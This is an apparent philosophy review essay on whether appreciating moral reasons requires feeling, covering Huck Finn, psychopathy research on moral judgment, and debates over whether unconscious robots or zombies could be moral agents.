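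The feeling also varies with whether people are judging themselves or others. Maurice Mandelbaum separated direct moral judgments, about what I must do now, from removed ones, about other people. His 1955 book on moral experience is the source of much of this talk of felt demands. If you read that a medieval king cheated his brother, you may judge that he acted wrongly, but nothing seems to be demanded of you. Coetsee's examples mostly concern what the person herself should do. Even Juliet, who is supposed to appreciate the pain as a reason for *Tybalt* to stop, feels directed to make him stop.

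Michael Gill has also raised doubts about moral phenomenology. In *Prolegomena to a future phenomenology of morals*, Horgan and Timmons (2008) discuss his doubts and Sinnott-Armstrong's, and consider what moral experiences have in common and what distinguishes them from other experiences. In *Moral phenomenology and a moral ontology of the human person*, Lacey maintains that the field can have a unified subject matter if philosophers start with the basis of moral experience in what human beings are. That may be enough to unify the field, but Coetsee needs more, because experiences with the same basis could still feel different, as hunger and thirst do.

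Evidence about how people report these experiences would help, but most of what exists addresses other questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments on how people experience guilt differently from shame, and envy differently from jealousy, along with studies of gratitude and other emotions. Sinnott-Armstrong would expect emotions to differ, but Coetsee can accept this too and say that a common felt authority accompanies them all. Researchers could ask people whether the demands raised by a broken promise, a desecrated grave and an unpaid debt would each seem to lapse if they stopped caring. But people might answer based on their beliefs about morality rather than how the demand felt. So Coetsee has to rely on readers who imagine being Sid and agree with her, and readers who disagree have no obvious way to find out who is right.

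### Huck's conscience

Coetsee begins with the hardest case for felt independence. Huck's conscience tells him to betray Jim, and it has all the marks she describes. Its authority seems to him to come from Providence and to bind him regardless of what he wants.

Huck's feeling for Jim fits the description much less well. In the novel he blames his choice on a wicked upbringing, as though a better-raised boy would not have had that feeling. Juliet likewise explains herself by saying that she is a softie. So Huck and Juliet, Coetsee's two main examples of implicit appreciation, both attribute the feeling that leads them to act rightly to their own peculiarities, and Huck attributes independent authority to the feeling that would have led him to act wrongly.

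Coetsee could say that Huck is mistaken about his own experience. Everyone he knows has taught him what moral demands sound like, so he would take any other demand for a temptation. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell whether Jim's claim *feels* independent to Huck or whether we suppose it does because we know it *is* independent of what Huck happens to like. She could also give up felt independence, which she presents only as a preliminary description, and keep the claim that some feeling is necessary.

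She has no reason to deny that Huck's conscience involves appreciation. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, points out that colour experience would still be colour experience even if it systematically misled us about the colours of things. Likewise, moral experience that systematically misled us would still be moral experience. Appreciation, which can be mistaken, should work the same way. If so, Huck appreciates Miss Watson's ownership of Jim as a moral reason to give him up, and Jim's friendship as a moral reason to hide him.

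But if feeling either pull counts as appreciating a reason, appreciation can't be what earns Huck credit. A boy who felt both pulls exactly as Huck does, but handed Jim over, would have appreciated everything Huck has. Huck deserves more credit because he acts on a moral reason, while the other boy acts on Miss Watson's ownership of Jim, which is not one.

This still needs refining, because Miss Watson did try to be good to Huck, and his gratitude for that may be a genuine moral reason to consider her interests, though a far weaker one than Jim's claim to be free. So, as Arpaly and Markovits require for moral worth, the reason that moves Huck must be one that makes his act right. It also shouldn't be an accident that he feels called on by the right thing. If he felt called on at random, we would think he was just lucky to get it right. Coetsee allows that tracking moral reasons may be necessary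 for appreciation, but tracking them seems more useful as a condition on credit.

If these conditions settle who earns credit, what does the feeling add? Coetsee must answer that someone could meet all of them and still be Silas. That answer concerns who counts as a moral agent at all, and it doesn't help us decide between Huck and the boy who hands Jim over.

McGrath hopes that moral experience can also present an action as right. A friend's need, for example, might cause an emotional reaction in which helping him seems right. Someone who acted on that experience would be responding to both the need and the rightness, which would satisfy philosophers on either side of the debate about moral worth. This is an attractive account of many good people, but it doesn't fit Huck, because helping Jim doesn't seem right to him.

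### Knowing and feeling

McGrath's account, unlike Coetsee's, gives an important role to emotion-like feeling, or affect. One of her examples is Maria von Herbert, who studied Kant's moral philosophy and wrote to him that she felt "a vast emptiness" and that nothing attracted her. McGrath stipulates that Maria understands what morality requires and why, but lacks any sense that things matter. In McGrath's view, this cuts her off from the best kind of access to moral value, just as the scientist in the black-and-white room is cut off from red.

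Kauppinen similarly distinguishes knowing that one is to blame from feeling it, as when Jean lies awake after robbing the orphan. He adds that the feeling makes a practical difference, because a wrong that one feels is harder to explain away. Someone who only knows that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity from a million enemy civilians may still look for a loophole or exaggerate the military advantage.

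Feelings also have limits that reasons don't. In a study that Kauppinen cites, people offered more money to treat one named and described child than to give the same treatment to a group of eight. He concludes that we can't fully grasp value beyond the limits of our emotions. That may be true of grasping how bad something is, but it would be strange to say the same of appreciating reasons. A donor who gives to the eight because there are eight of them seems to appreciate the stronger reason, even if the one child moves her more. Coetsee can agree, because she doesn't treat vividness as the mark of a moral reason. So can McGrath, who holds that people can make justified moral judgments without feeling anything, just as you can know that a friend is wearing a blue shirt without seeing it, because he texted you.

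Coetsee has four reasons for not basing her account on emotion. Theories of emotion usually explain how we represent value in general, so they leave open which emotions present *moral* reasons. Many psychologists think that emotions involve motivation or readiness to act, which the demon lacks. Researchers also disagree about what an emotion is, and some deny that feeling is essential to it. Lastly, she wants to allow for both her Kantian who resembles Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, and a God without passions, who also seems able to appreciate moral reasons and would still be conscious.

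The worry about which emotions are moral applies to Coetsee too, since she has had such difficulty saying which felt directions are moral. The God without passions is also an odd example to support her view, because it is hard to imagine an almighty being feeling under anyone's jurisdiction. Kant himself thought that a perfectly good will needs no "ought", because it already wills what is right.

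The Spock-like Kantian is a better example, though he might not fit Kant's own view. Kauppinen quotes Kant as saying that any consciousness of obligation depends on "moral feeling". Kauppinen also doesn't require a full emotion. A feeling that something is bad and calls for a response may be enough, even without the motives and beliefs that usually go with it. If the Spock-like Kantian has such a feeling, Kauppinen and Coetsee may disagree only about whether to call it emotional.

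Coetsee and Kauppinen really do disagree if Spock's experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, since Kauppinen denies that anyone can fully grasp value through a neutral state. Clive's belief that the woman is in danger suggests what such a state might be like, because evidence can compel us to believe something without stirring any emotion. But the comparison also makes Spock uncomfortably similar to the Silas who learned the correct moral theory from an expert. That Silas also reached his conclusions as if they followed from a proof, and Coetsee thought him blind. She has to say that Spock feels something Silas doesn't, even though neither of them ever feels sorry for anyone.

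## What do people with psychopathy understand about right and wrong?

Coetsee warns her readers not to confuse Silas with real patients, and refers them to Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, who in 2017 cautioned philosophers about how they interpret research on psychopathy. They are among several writers who doubt that people with the condition have any distinctive moral impairment. Other philosophers have been more confident that there is one. Neil Levy, for example, claims that psychopaths lack "the relevant moral knowledge for distinctively moral responsibility" (quoted in Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, 2016).

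The research still matters to Coetsee's argument because a counterexample to her view would have to be someone who had never felt called on to act. People with psychopathy are the obvious candidates, because the condition begins early in life and involves unusually weak emotions.

### Hare's checklist

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the modern description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He described people who were charming and dishonest, felt little anxiety or guilt, formed no lasting intimate relationships, and did not plan ahead or learn from punishment. Most researchers now use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician interviews the person at length, reads their records, and scores 20 items on a three-point scale, as *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*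 explains. The maximum score is 40, and according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, Hare diagnoses psychopathy at 30.

Some items, such as superficial charm, shallow feeling and lack of remorse, concern a person's emotions and dealings with others. The rest concern an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Someone could score zero on five items and still reach 30, so the diagnosis doesn't guarantee any one trait, including lack of remorse.

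Antisocial personality disorder, the nearest diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, is similar to psychopathy but not equivalent, as May (2018) notes in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*. The diagnosis depends largely on a record of bad conduct, while Hare's checklist gives more weight to charm and coldness. A violent man who is often ashamed of himself might qualify for the diagnosis but score well below 30 on the checklist.

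Many studies use questionnaires instead of the checklist, with students or members of the public reporting their own psychopathic traits. A student with a high score may be rather callous, but is unlikely to be much like Cleckley's patients, let alone Silas.

### Pyjamas in a restaurant

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) introduces a test that psychologists first developed for children with two examples: wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, while hitting the waiter for no reason is morally wrong. In the test, the researcher describes a series of bad acts and asks whether each would be acceptable if somebody in charge allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair still isn't.

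James Blair gave the test to adults with psychopathy in 1995. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having a psychopathic disorder. They tended to treat the two kinds of act alike. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims can't see that suffering is a reason not to hurt someone, whatever the authorities say.

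That is close to what Coetsee says about Silas, but it doesn't fit the mistake the patients made. If they couldn't see why suffering matters, we would expect them to say that hitting the waiter was fine with the manager's permission. Instead, they said that wearing pyjamas would be wrong even with permission. A lack of empathy doesn't obviously explain why their answers were too strict.

Perhaps the patients condemned everything to look good, since someone hoping for release may think that is the safest answer. But a patient who knew which acts were moral violations could have made a better impression by condemning only those. May mentions the suggestion that such answers are a futile attempt to show knowledge of right and wrong. Cima and colleagues add that the adults were answering questions written for children, and that young people with psychopathic tendencies seem to make the opposite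 error, calling most things permissible.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that the community regards only half of the listed acts as moral violations, and asked each prisoner to decide which half. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well the prisoners did.

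However, May points out that two parts of the checklist did predict mistakes. Prisoners with weaker emotions or more antisocial traits sorted the acts less accurately. The result for weak emotions, which the overall score concealed, is more interesting for Coetsee. *Psychopaths and blame* makes a similar criticism and adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. If so, the task may have measured general ability at least as much as moral understanding.

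Telling prisoners what the community thinks also turns the task into a test of whether they know what other people count as moral, which is less than appreciating a moral reason. A visitor to a foreign country might learn which acts the locals regard as really wrong and which merely break a rule, and sort the acts perfectly without agreeing with the locals about any of them. The Silas who learned the whole correct moral theory from an expert would also get full marks.

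The test may not even identify moral judgments. Daniel Kelly and his colleagues asked people about training soldiers by physically abusing them. Most thought this was very bad, but only if government policy prohibited it. By the usual standard, they were treating a rule against beating people up as a convention, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't understand morality.

### Would you push him?

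Cima and colleagues used dilemmas instead. In the best known, a runaway train is about to kill five people. You can save them by flipping a switch that sends the train down a track where it will kill one person or, in another version, by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable, and one theory is that the thought of pushing someone to his death horrifies us. If so, people who feel less horror should be more willing to push.

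The researchers compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men who had no convictions. The psychopathic offenders seemed to have flatter emotions, since a stressful task raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in them. Everyone answered 21 dilemmas, 14 of which involved hurting somebody directly, as in pushing the man. All three groups were more reluctant in those 14 cases, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

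That is a lot to conclude from 14 people. The psychopathic group said yes more often than the other groups in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where hurting someone directly would benefit others, and in four of those 8 the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Differences of that size could easily be real and still fail a significance test in such a small sample. Cima and colleagues also say that everyone in the psychopathic group scored at least 26, but report an average of 27.08 with a standard deviation of 8.61. One of these figures must be wrong, because the scores couldn't be that spread out around that average if nobody scored below 26.

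Another small study had a different result. According to Marshall and colleagues, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested 48 prisoners and found that those with psychopathy were more willing than the others to sacrifice one person in dilemmas that didn't involve direct harm, such as the one with the switch. Among the prisoners with psychopathy, those with little anxiety were also more willing than the more anxious ones to harm someone directly.

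The wording of the question matters too. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you...?", which asks people to predict their own behavior. A man may think it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge and still admit that he would do it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated the two questions in a study of 102 French students. Students with more psychopathic traits differed in what they would choose, but not in what they judged acceptable. This fits the slogan about knowing and not caring better than the Dutch results do. People who don't care should give unusual answers about what they *would* do, and the Dutch offenders didn't.

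### Adding up the studies

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Besides dilemmas, the studies used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people rank reasons for and against, say, stealing a drug to save a dying wife. People score high if they appeal to general principles and low if they think about punishment or their own interests. The researchers separately pooled results from questionnaires on how relevant people find various moral concerns. The table shows the average correlations with psychopathy. A correlation of 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative correlation means that the measure falls as psychopathy rises.

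| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Readiness to sacrifice one person for several | .16 |
| Less advanced answers on Kohlberg's tests | .10 (not significant) |
| Concern about harm | −.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −.17 |
| Concern about purity | −.15 |
| Concern about authority | −.14 |
| Concern about loyalty to one's group | −.07 (not significant) |

For the dilemmas and Kohlberg's tests together, the correlation was .14, so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be too high, because the published studies averaged .18 and the unpublished ones only .03, though the difference wasn't quite significant. Marshall and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence weighs against a pronounced, general moral deficit.

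But the average is weak evidence about people like Cleckley's patients. Only 413 of the participants, fewer than one in ten, came from prisons, forensic hospitals or psychiatric settings, according to the researchers' list of samples. Only two of the dilemma studies, the Dutch one and the one by Koenigs and colleagues, used Hare's revised checklist, and their results support different conclusions. The analysis found no difference between types of sample, but it probably included too few studies of each type to detect one.

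The scoring is also debatable. Marshall and colleagues counted a readiness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of atypical moral judgment. Plenty of moral philosophers would flip the switch, and some would push the man off the footbridge, because five deaths are worse than one. They may be wrong, but that is a moral reason, so they can hardly be blind to such reasons. And someone might give the usual answer, that he wouldn't push the man, because he doesn't care enough to act.

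The figures for moral concerns may be more relevant to Silas. Marshall and colleagues don't treat these differences as deficits, because they see giving different weight to harm or purity as more like having different tastes in food than making a mistake. That caution seems sensible for most purposes, but a man who says that other people's suffering has little bearing on what is right sounds more like Silas than a man with unusual views about trolley dilemmas does. Still, the correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm is modest, and psychopathy was also associated with less concern about other moral matters.

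*Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (2018) also reports that, among 121 students and 205 other adults, people with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about preventing harm and promoting justice but showed no deficit in moral judgment. Marshall and colleagues seem to have already included both samples before the paper was published, so these results don't add new support.

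Harm may be too broad a category. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, ran three studies that separated hurting people from frightening them. Psychopathy made hardly any difference to judgments about physical harm, but it impaired judgments about causing fear. This fits other evidence that people with psychopathy have trouble recognising fear in faces. Somebody who doesn't notice that a threat has terrified his neighbour may see nothing wrong with the threat. He has missed a fact about his neighbour, whereas Silas knows that Benvolio is in pain.

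Newer analyses of dilemmas also suggest that the old studies mixed together different influences on people's choices. A man who refuses to push the stranger may be respecting the rule against killing, or he may simply prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a model that estimates these influences separately, along with how far people respond to consequences. Across a number of studies, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral rules and less inclined to do nothing. In several samples, they were also less sensitive to consequences, which does not fit well with the popular picture of psychopaths as people who coldly calculate the greater good. The most consistent finding is the reduced sensitivity to rules, which seems to arise partly because these people misjudge what society's rules are and partly because they hold different standards themselves.

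Different parts of the checklist can also be related to moral judgment in opposite ways. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with higher scores for emotional coldness were *less* willing to sacrifice one person to save several in one of the conditions. If other traits on the checklist are linked to greater willingness, the total score could show no relation to moral judgment even though several of its parts are related to it.

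### Knowing what to do, and not doing it

People whose emotions change in adulthood offer a different comparison. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man who had managed his work and family life well until a tumour and the operation to remove it damaged the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he made a series of ruinous decisions. Yet when they tested him on paper, he could think of ways to deal with awkward social situations, foresee the likely consequences, and reason about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. Neurologists call this condition acquired sociopathy.

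This man may be the closest medical case to the Silas who works out what morality requires and feels no pull towards it. But unlike Silas, he mainly ruined his own life. Whatever he had lost had given force to his reasons for looking after himself as well as his reasons for considering other people.

Patients of this kind also judge most moral dilemmas normally. The main exception, described by Cima and colleagues, is that these patients are more willing than other people to approve of hurting one person directly for the sake of several. They have lost much of their feeling but only a small part of ordinary moral judgment. May likewise says that frontal damage in later life impairs motivation more than judgment.

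These patients can't refute Coetsee, though, because they had normal feelings for decades before their injury. She can treat them like the nurse who fetches the morphine without feeling anything. The patient Allman and Woodward describe, whose brain was damaged early in life, seems to have lost more. She saw no reason for the concentration camp survivor to feel guilty. This difference fits the idea that people need feelings while they are learning to see what matters, and need them less afterwards.

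May is a rationalist. He thinks moral judgment depends on reasoning and feelings matter only insofar as they help us reason. But he can accept that feelings help children learn about morality. In his view, a small child can't attend to everything and has to start learning about other people before she can reason well. Feelings direct her attention to a friend's tears before she can work out that they matter. A child who lacks those feelings will miss such things and may grow up with a poor grasp of the moral domain.

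Coetsee would agree that early feelings matter, but for a different reason. May explains how people come to grasp moral reasons, whereas she says what grasping them consists in. Someone may need stabilisers to learn to ride a bicycle, but having used them isn't part of what riding is. The evidence about age and brain damage all concerns learning, so it fits her view and May's equally well.

### What is missing?

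So far the findings allow at least three accounts of what goes wrong in psychopathy, and they have quite different implications for Silas.

Blair and Levy think that people with psychopathy lack moral understanding. If they're right, people with psychopathy resemble Silas. The usual explanation for this lack is that they don't feel for victims, which would give Coetsee's view some support. But the best evidence for a serious failure of understanding was Blair's small study, and the larger study by Aharoni and colleagues didn't confirm its finding for psychopathy as a whole.

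Cima and colleagues think that people with psychopathy understand right and wrong but don't care. Marshall and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest explanation of their own results, though they consider others. A similar idea appears in work by Andrea Glenn and her colleagues, who scanned the brains of people with psychopathy living outside prison while they considered dilemmas. They gave the same answers as others, but had less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and more in a region associated with abstract reasoning. May warns that the amygdala also takes part in learning and inference, so less activity there needn't mean only less feeling. The scans therefore don't establish that these people were working out by reasoning what others know by feeling.

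Coetsee need not deny that people can know an act is wrong and not care, since she allows for a demon who feels called on to act but has no desire to. But the demon still feels called on, whereas the people in these studies are supposed to feel very little. Cima and colleagues' account is compatible with her view, because they say that normal emotions are probably most important for guiding action and for "generating an appreciation of these distinctions". Despite the slogan in their paper's title, they don't claim that psychopaths appreciate what they know.

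May puts more emphasis on failures of reasoning and self-control. People with psychopathy are impulsive and easily distracted, overestimate their own importance, and learn poorly from punishment. He retells Hare's story about a burglar whom an old man interrupted. When the old man wouldn't stop screaming, the burglar beat him until he gave in, then lay down to rest and slept until the police woke him.

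A person who merely lacked concern for others would have left. The burglar seems to have been about as bad at responding to his own interests as to the old man's. Psychopathy is therefore a poor model for someone blind only to moral reasons, as Coetsee describes Silas. The case also makes it harder to use psychopathy to show that appreciating *moral* reasons requires a special feeling, because the burglar seems to have needed whatever he was missing for prudence too.

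These accounts may be compatible. Weak emotions may make a child attend less to other people, and poor attention may leave gaps in what she understands. If she also has little self-control, both problems can lead her to behave badly. People who reach 30 on the checklist through different combinations of traits may also have different impairments.

### What the evidence can do to Silas

This research can't show that Silas is impossible, because Coetsee's argument depends only on our being able to describe him coherently, and studying more prisoners couldn't refute a coherent description. But the research does affect how easily such a description should persuade us. In the inverted-feeling argument, we imagine changing a man's feelings and leaving everything else about him alone. In the people that psychologists have studied, reduced feeling comes with differences in what they notice, how they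 learn and how well they plan. A functionalist would expect these differences. They don't prove that feeling is nothing over and above its effects, but they do mean that no clinical case has been like the wired Silas.

The research counts more directly against a stronger view than Coetsee's, that nobody can judge an act wrong without normal emotion. People with flat emotions often make ordinary moral judgments, at least about the cases on the questionnaires. Coetsee can accept this, because she never said that judging requires feeling. But the research does make her account of blame harder to accept. American courts normally hold people with psychopathy responsible for their crimes. Suppose that Hare's burglar knew it was wrong to beat the old man, but had never felt that anyone's pain called for a response. Most people would still blame him. If being a moral agent requires appreciating moral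 reasons, and appreciating them requires such feeling, then he wasn't a moral agent and blame seems out of place. Coetsee could accept that conclusion, as Levy would, or she could say that knowing the act was wrong is enough for blame, though not for praise.

She could also doubt that such a man exists. A low cortisol response shows that someone reacts weakly to stress, and the checklist measures coldness only by degrees. Felt direction, as she describes it, need not be an emotion, so even a very cold man might have it. The researchers didn't ask participants in any of these experiments whether another person's pain had ever struck them as a reason to stop. Asking would be difficult, since habitual lying is one of the traits clinicians look for when diagnosing psychopathy.

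## Could a machine appreciate a moral reason?

Someone who had never felt called on to act would test Coetsee's account, but researchers have not identified such a person. A robot that handled moral problems well but felt nothing might be a clearer case. Either it would appreciate moral reasons without feeling, or it would handle moral problems well without appreciating those reasons.

Coetsee takes the second view and concludes that robots cannot be "full-fledged moral agents" unless they are phenomenally conscious. On her account, the nurse who no longer feels anything when she fetches morphine still qualifies because of what she once felt, but a robot that has never felt anything doesn't.

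Coetsee says that this conclusion goes against John Sullins, who has written on when a robot is a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists an earlier paper by Sullins among views that don't require consciousness because they adopt new, more inclusive criteria for moral agency. If Sullins argues the same way in the paper Coetsee has in mind, he and Coetsee may partly be disagreeing about what to call a moral agent. Semler opposes Coetsee more directly, because she keeps the usual demanding criteria and argues that something without feelings could meet them.

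### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel glad or guilty about either. Véliz accepts that we can imagine a zombie doing good and harm, as a hurricane can. But she argues that it makes no sense to think of it as a moral agent, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain feels like.

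Véliz thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies, though they resemble us only in some of the tasks they perform. If a robot offered to carry people's heavy shopping, the strain on someone's arms wouldn't, in her view, be a reason for the robot, because it would only be following an instruction, with no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She adds that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and can only program it differently.

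That last remark no longer fits every machine. People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often change a chatbot's answer by typing in an argument, without reprogramming anything. Véliz can reply that the argument is just another input, and that nothing in the conversation matters to the chatbot. But her case then depends on the claim that nothing can matter to something that doesn't feel. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire implies otherwise. If wanting something consists in a certain kind of learning from reward, a robot that felt nothing might still want to spare people's arms.

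Véliz and Coetsee also set different conditions. Véliz requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity for pleasure and pain. Silas itches and can be titillated, so he is sentient, and her condition alone doesn't explain what is wrong with him. If Coetsee's Spock-like Kantian felt the force of moral demands but couldn't feel pleasure or pain, he would meet Coetsee's condition but not Véliz's.

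### Wrongness and the colour red

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that robots could not replicate moral judgment even in principle. As Semler reports the argument, nobody can turn morality into a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to deliberate about it. They also suggested that moral judgment may need a "phenomenal quality". In 2017 Talbot, Jenkins and Purves went further and claimed that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious.

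Semler replies that the point about rules is about programming and has nothing to do with consciousness. This seems right, and the point about rules matters less now that engineers train language models on huge amounts of text instead of writing rules for them. A model might learn to tell kind remarks from unkind ones even if nobody could state the difference. McDowell's supporters may doubt that it could do this without sharing our outlook, but they would still have to show that sharing it requires feeling.

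Rodogno (2016) argues that feeling is needed by comparing the concept *morally wrong* with the concept *red*. A blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches could learn which things are red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But people connect colours with moods such as calmness because of how the colours look, and Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp these connections. Someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

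Semler thinks this requirement is too strict. The blind woman has the concept of red even if she can't make a few of the inferences, and she can learn that blue calms people by asking them or by studying the brain. She might even guess that red suggests anger from knowing that blood and fire are red.

Still, the blind woman learns all this from people who can see. If nobody had ever seen anything, people with such devices might have had a concept of a certain frequency of light, but they probably wouldn't have had the concept of red. A machine that learned the word "wrong" from human writing would depend on us in the same way. Perhaps that doesn't matter, since most people can think about elms even though they rely on others to tell them which trees are elms. But the example leaves open whether creatures that had never felt anything could have come up with the concept of wrongness themselves.

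### Building a moral agent without feeling

Semler imagines that computer scientists have asked some philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. She uses "moral agent" to mean, roughly, something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The builders can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It may have access consciousness, which Semler thinks every moral agent needs. She then considers four capacities that a moral agent needs.

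The robot must first be able to act intentionally. On the standard theory, it does so when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behavior in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she needn't feel any longing for it.

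But Kaitlyn and Thea do have feelings at other times. Their cases show that a particular belief or desire can occur without being felt, but they don't show that something that had never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. To support this further claim, Semler points out that the most popular theories of belief don't mention feeling. Philosophers who think that what a state represents depends on how it feels will reject those theories. Coetsee borrows from these philosophers without committing herself to their general view.

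The robot also needs moral concepts, and Semler doesn't think producing the right words is enough. Something that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute, and a moral agent should be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions. The hardest concept for the robot is presumably pain. We think of our own pain partly through how it feels, but we also have a concept of pain that we use when somebody else is suffering. The robot could have this second concept. It would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

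Next comes responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three parts:

- **Sensitivity:** The robot must notice which features of a situation matter morally. People often do this by feeling something, but they can also recognise a violation of someone's rights from a description, without feeling anything about it.
- **Recognising reasons as reasons:** Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander, or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He must see the injury as counting against the quick way, and not merely as something that falls under the heading of morality.
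- **Control:** The robot's decisions must change when the reasons change. If it is dividing money between two people and learns that one of them stole from the other, this should affect how it divides the money.

The second part comes closest to appreciation in Coetsee's sense, and Semler's argument for it is the least convincing. She says that an agent recognises a reason so long as the information "features as a reason" when it evaluates what to do. But an account of appreciation has to explain what it is for information to feature as a reason. Her example is a robot that believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. This robot is nearly Juliet's opposite, because it has an explicit moral belief and helps from a desire to do right. It might be a moral agent, but it wouldn't show that implicit appreciation is possible without feeling. Semler says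 elsewhere that the robot could simply want other people to be well off, which would bring it closer to Juliet.

Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, but denies that they have to. People sometimes work out what to do without feeling drawn either way, and sometimes they have to act against the stronger feeling. She mentions Ronald Arkin's claim that weapons without a human operator might behave more ethically than soldiers, because fear and frustration wouldn't affect them. If we learned that someone had made a long series of good decisions without feelings playing any part, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This argument is persuasive about the decisions. But if the person had once had such feelings, Coetsee could treat her like the nurse.

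The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Hills's six abilities involve explaining and inferring, and Semler sees no reason any of them should require feeling. But Aaltola argues that moral agents need affective empathy (feeling something of what another person feels), because this is what people with psychopathy lack. Semler answers that people with psychopathy may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't moral agents, other problems such as poor self-control might explain why. The burglar who fell asleep in his victim's house supports her answer, since his problems went beyond a lack of empathy.

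Semler also argues that we often understand experiences we have never had. Mel has been sad, but if she claimed on that basis to understand depression, a depressed friend could fairly object. People who have never been refugees understand that it matters morally whether someone is one. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine how an octopus feels. Véliz could reply that Mel and the rest of us have felt bad, and that perhaps this small acquaintance with suffering is what allows us to understand the rest. Semler's examples don't answer this, because everyone in them can feel. Semler admits her conclusion is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

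Semler's final example is a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that what it did was wrong and can explain why. It can also give its reasons for acting, and it offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only an idea of how it feels to suffer harm. Semler sees no reason this should stop us from holding the zombie responsible, and thinks that anyone who disagrees should have to give a reason.

### No feeling and the wrong feeling

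Semler asks for an explanation of why knowing that pain is bad, without ever having felt it, isn't enough for understanding wrongness. Semler also asks why having felt something bad would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

Coetsee's argument about inverted feelings suggests an answer to the first. If Silas can have all of Juliet's dispositions and still not appreciate Benvolio's pain, because it titillates him, then dispositions aren't enough, and Semler's robot has only dispositions.

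But we suspect that Silas helps for the thrill, even though Coetsee has told us that he doesn't, and nobody could suspect this of a robot that feels nothing. So Semler could accept Coetsee's verdict on Silas and still defend the robot by saying that the right dispositions are enough unless the wrong kind of feeling corrupts them.

Coetsee's other examples don't rule this out. In most of them, Silas has an unsuitable feeling, such as an itch or a sense of being weirded out. The exception is the Silas who learns moral theory from an expert, but he ignores his conclusions when deciding what to do, whereas Semler's robot acts on its conclusions. Unlike any of these versions of Silas, Semler's zombie does everything that Juliet does while feeling nothing, and people disagree about whether it appreciates moral reasons.

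Kauppinen's discussion of Jean, the former convict who robs an orphan, offers Coetsee some help. The zombie can explain why what it did was wrong, but it will never lie awake feeling guilty, as Jean does, so perhaps it never *fully* grasps what it did. However, Coetsee can trace Jean's knowledge to earlier feelings but not the zombie's. She would therefore have to deny that the zombie knows enough to be blamed, and Semler would ask what else it needs to know.

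Philosophers who define feelings by their causes and effects will say that the robot Semler describes is impossible, because a robot with all of Juliet's dispositions would also have her feelings. If they are right, Coetsee would be right that moral agents must be conscious, but her requirement wouldn't exclude any robot that was enough like Juliet.

### Holding a zombie responsible

Semler's definition of a moral agent includes being able to be morally responsible, and philosophers also disagree about whether that requires feeling. Neil Levy argues that only access consciousness is necessary. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out Levy's argument in five steps:

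1. Zombies never experience anything.
2. Even so, they have every ability that we have.
3. Our abilities, such as weighing reasons and controlling ourselves, are enough to make us morally responsible.
4. So zombies have abilities that are enough to make them morally responsible too.
5. So an agent can be morally responsible without phenomenal consciousness.

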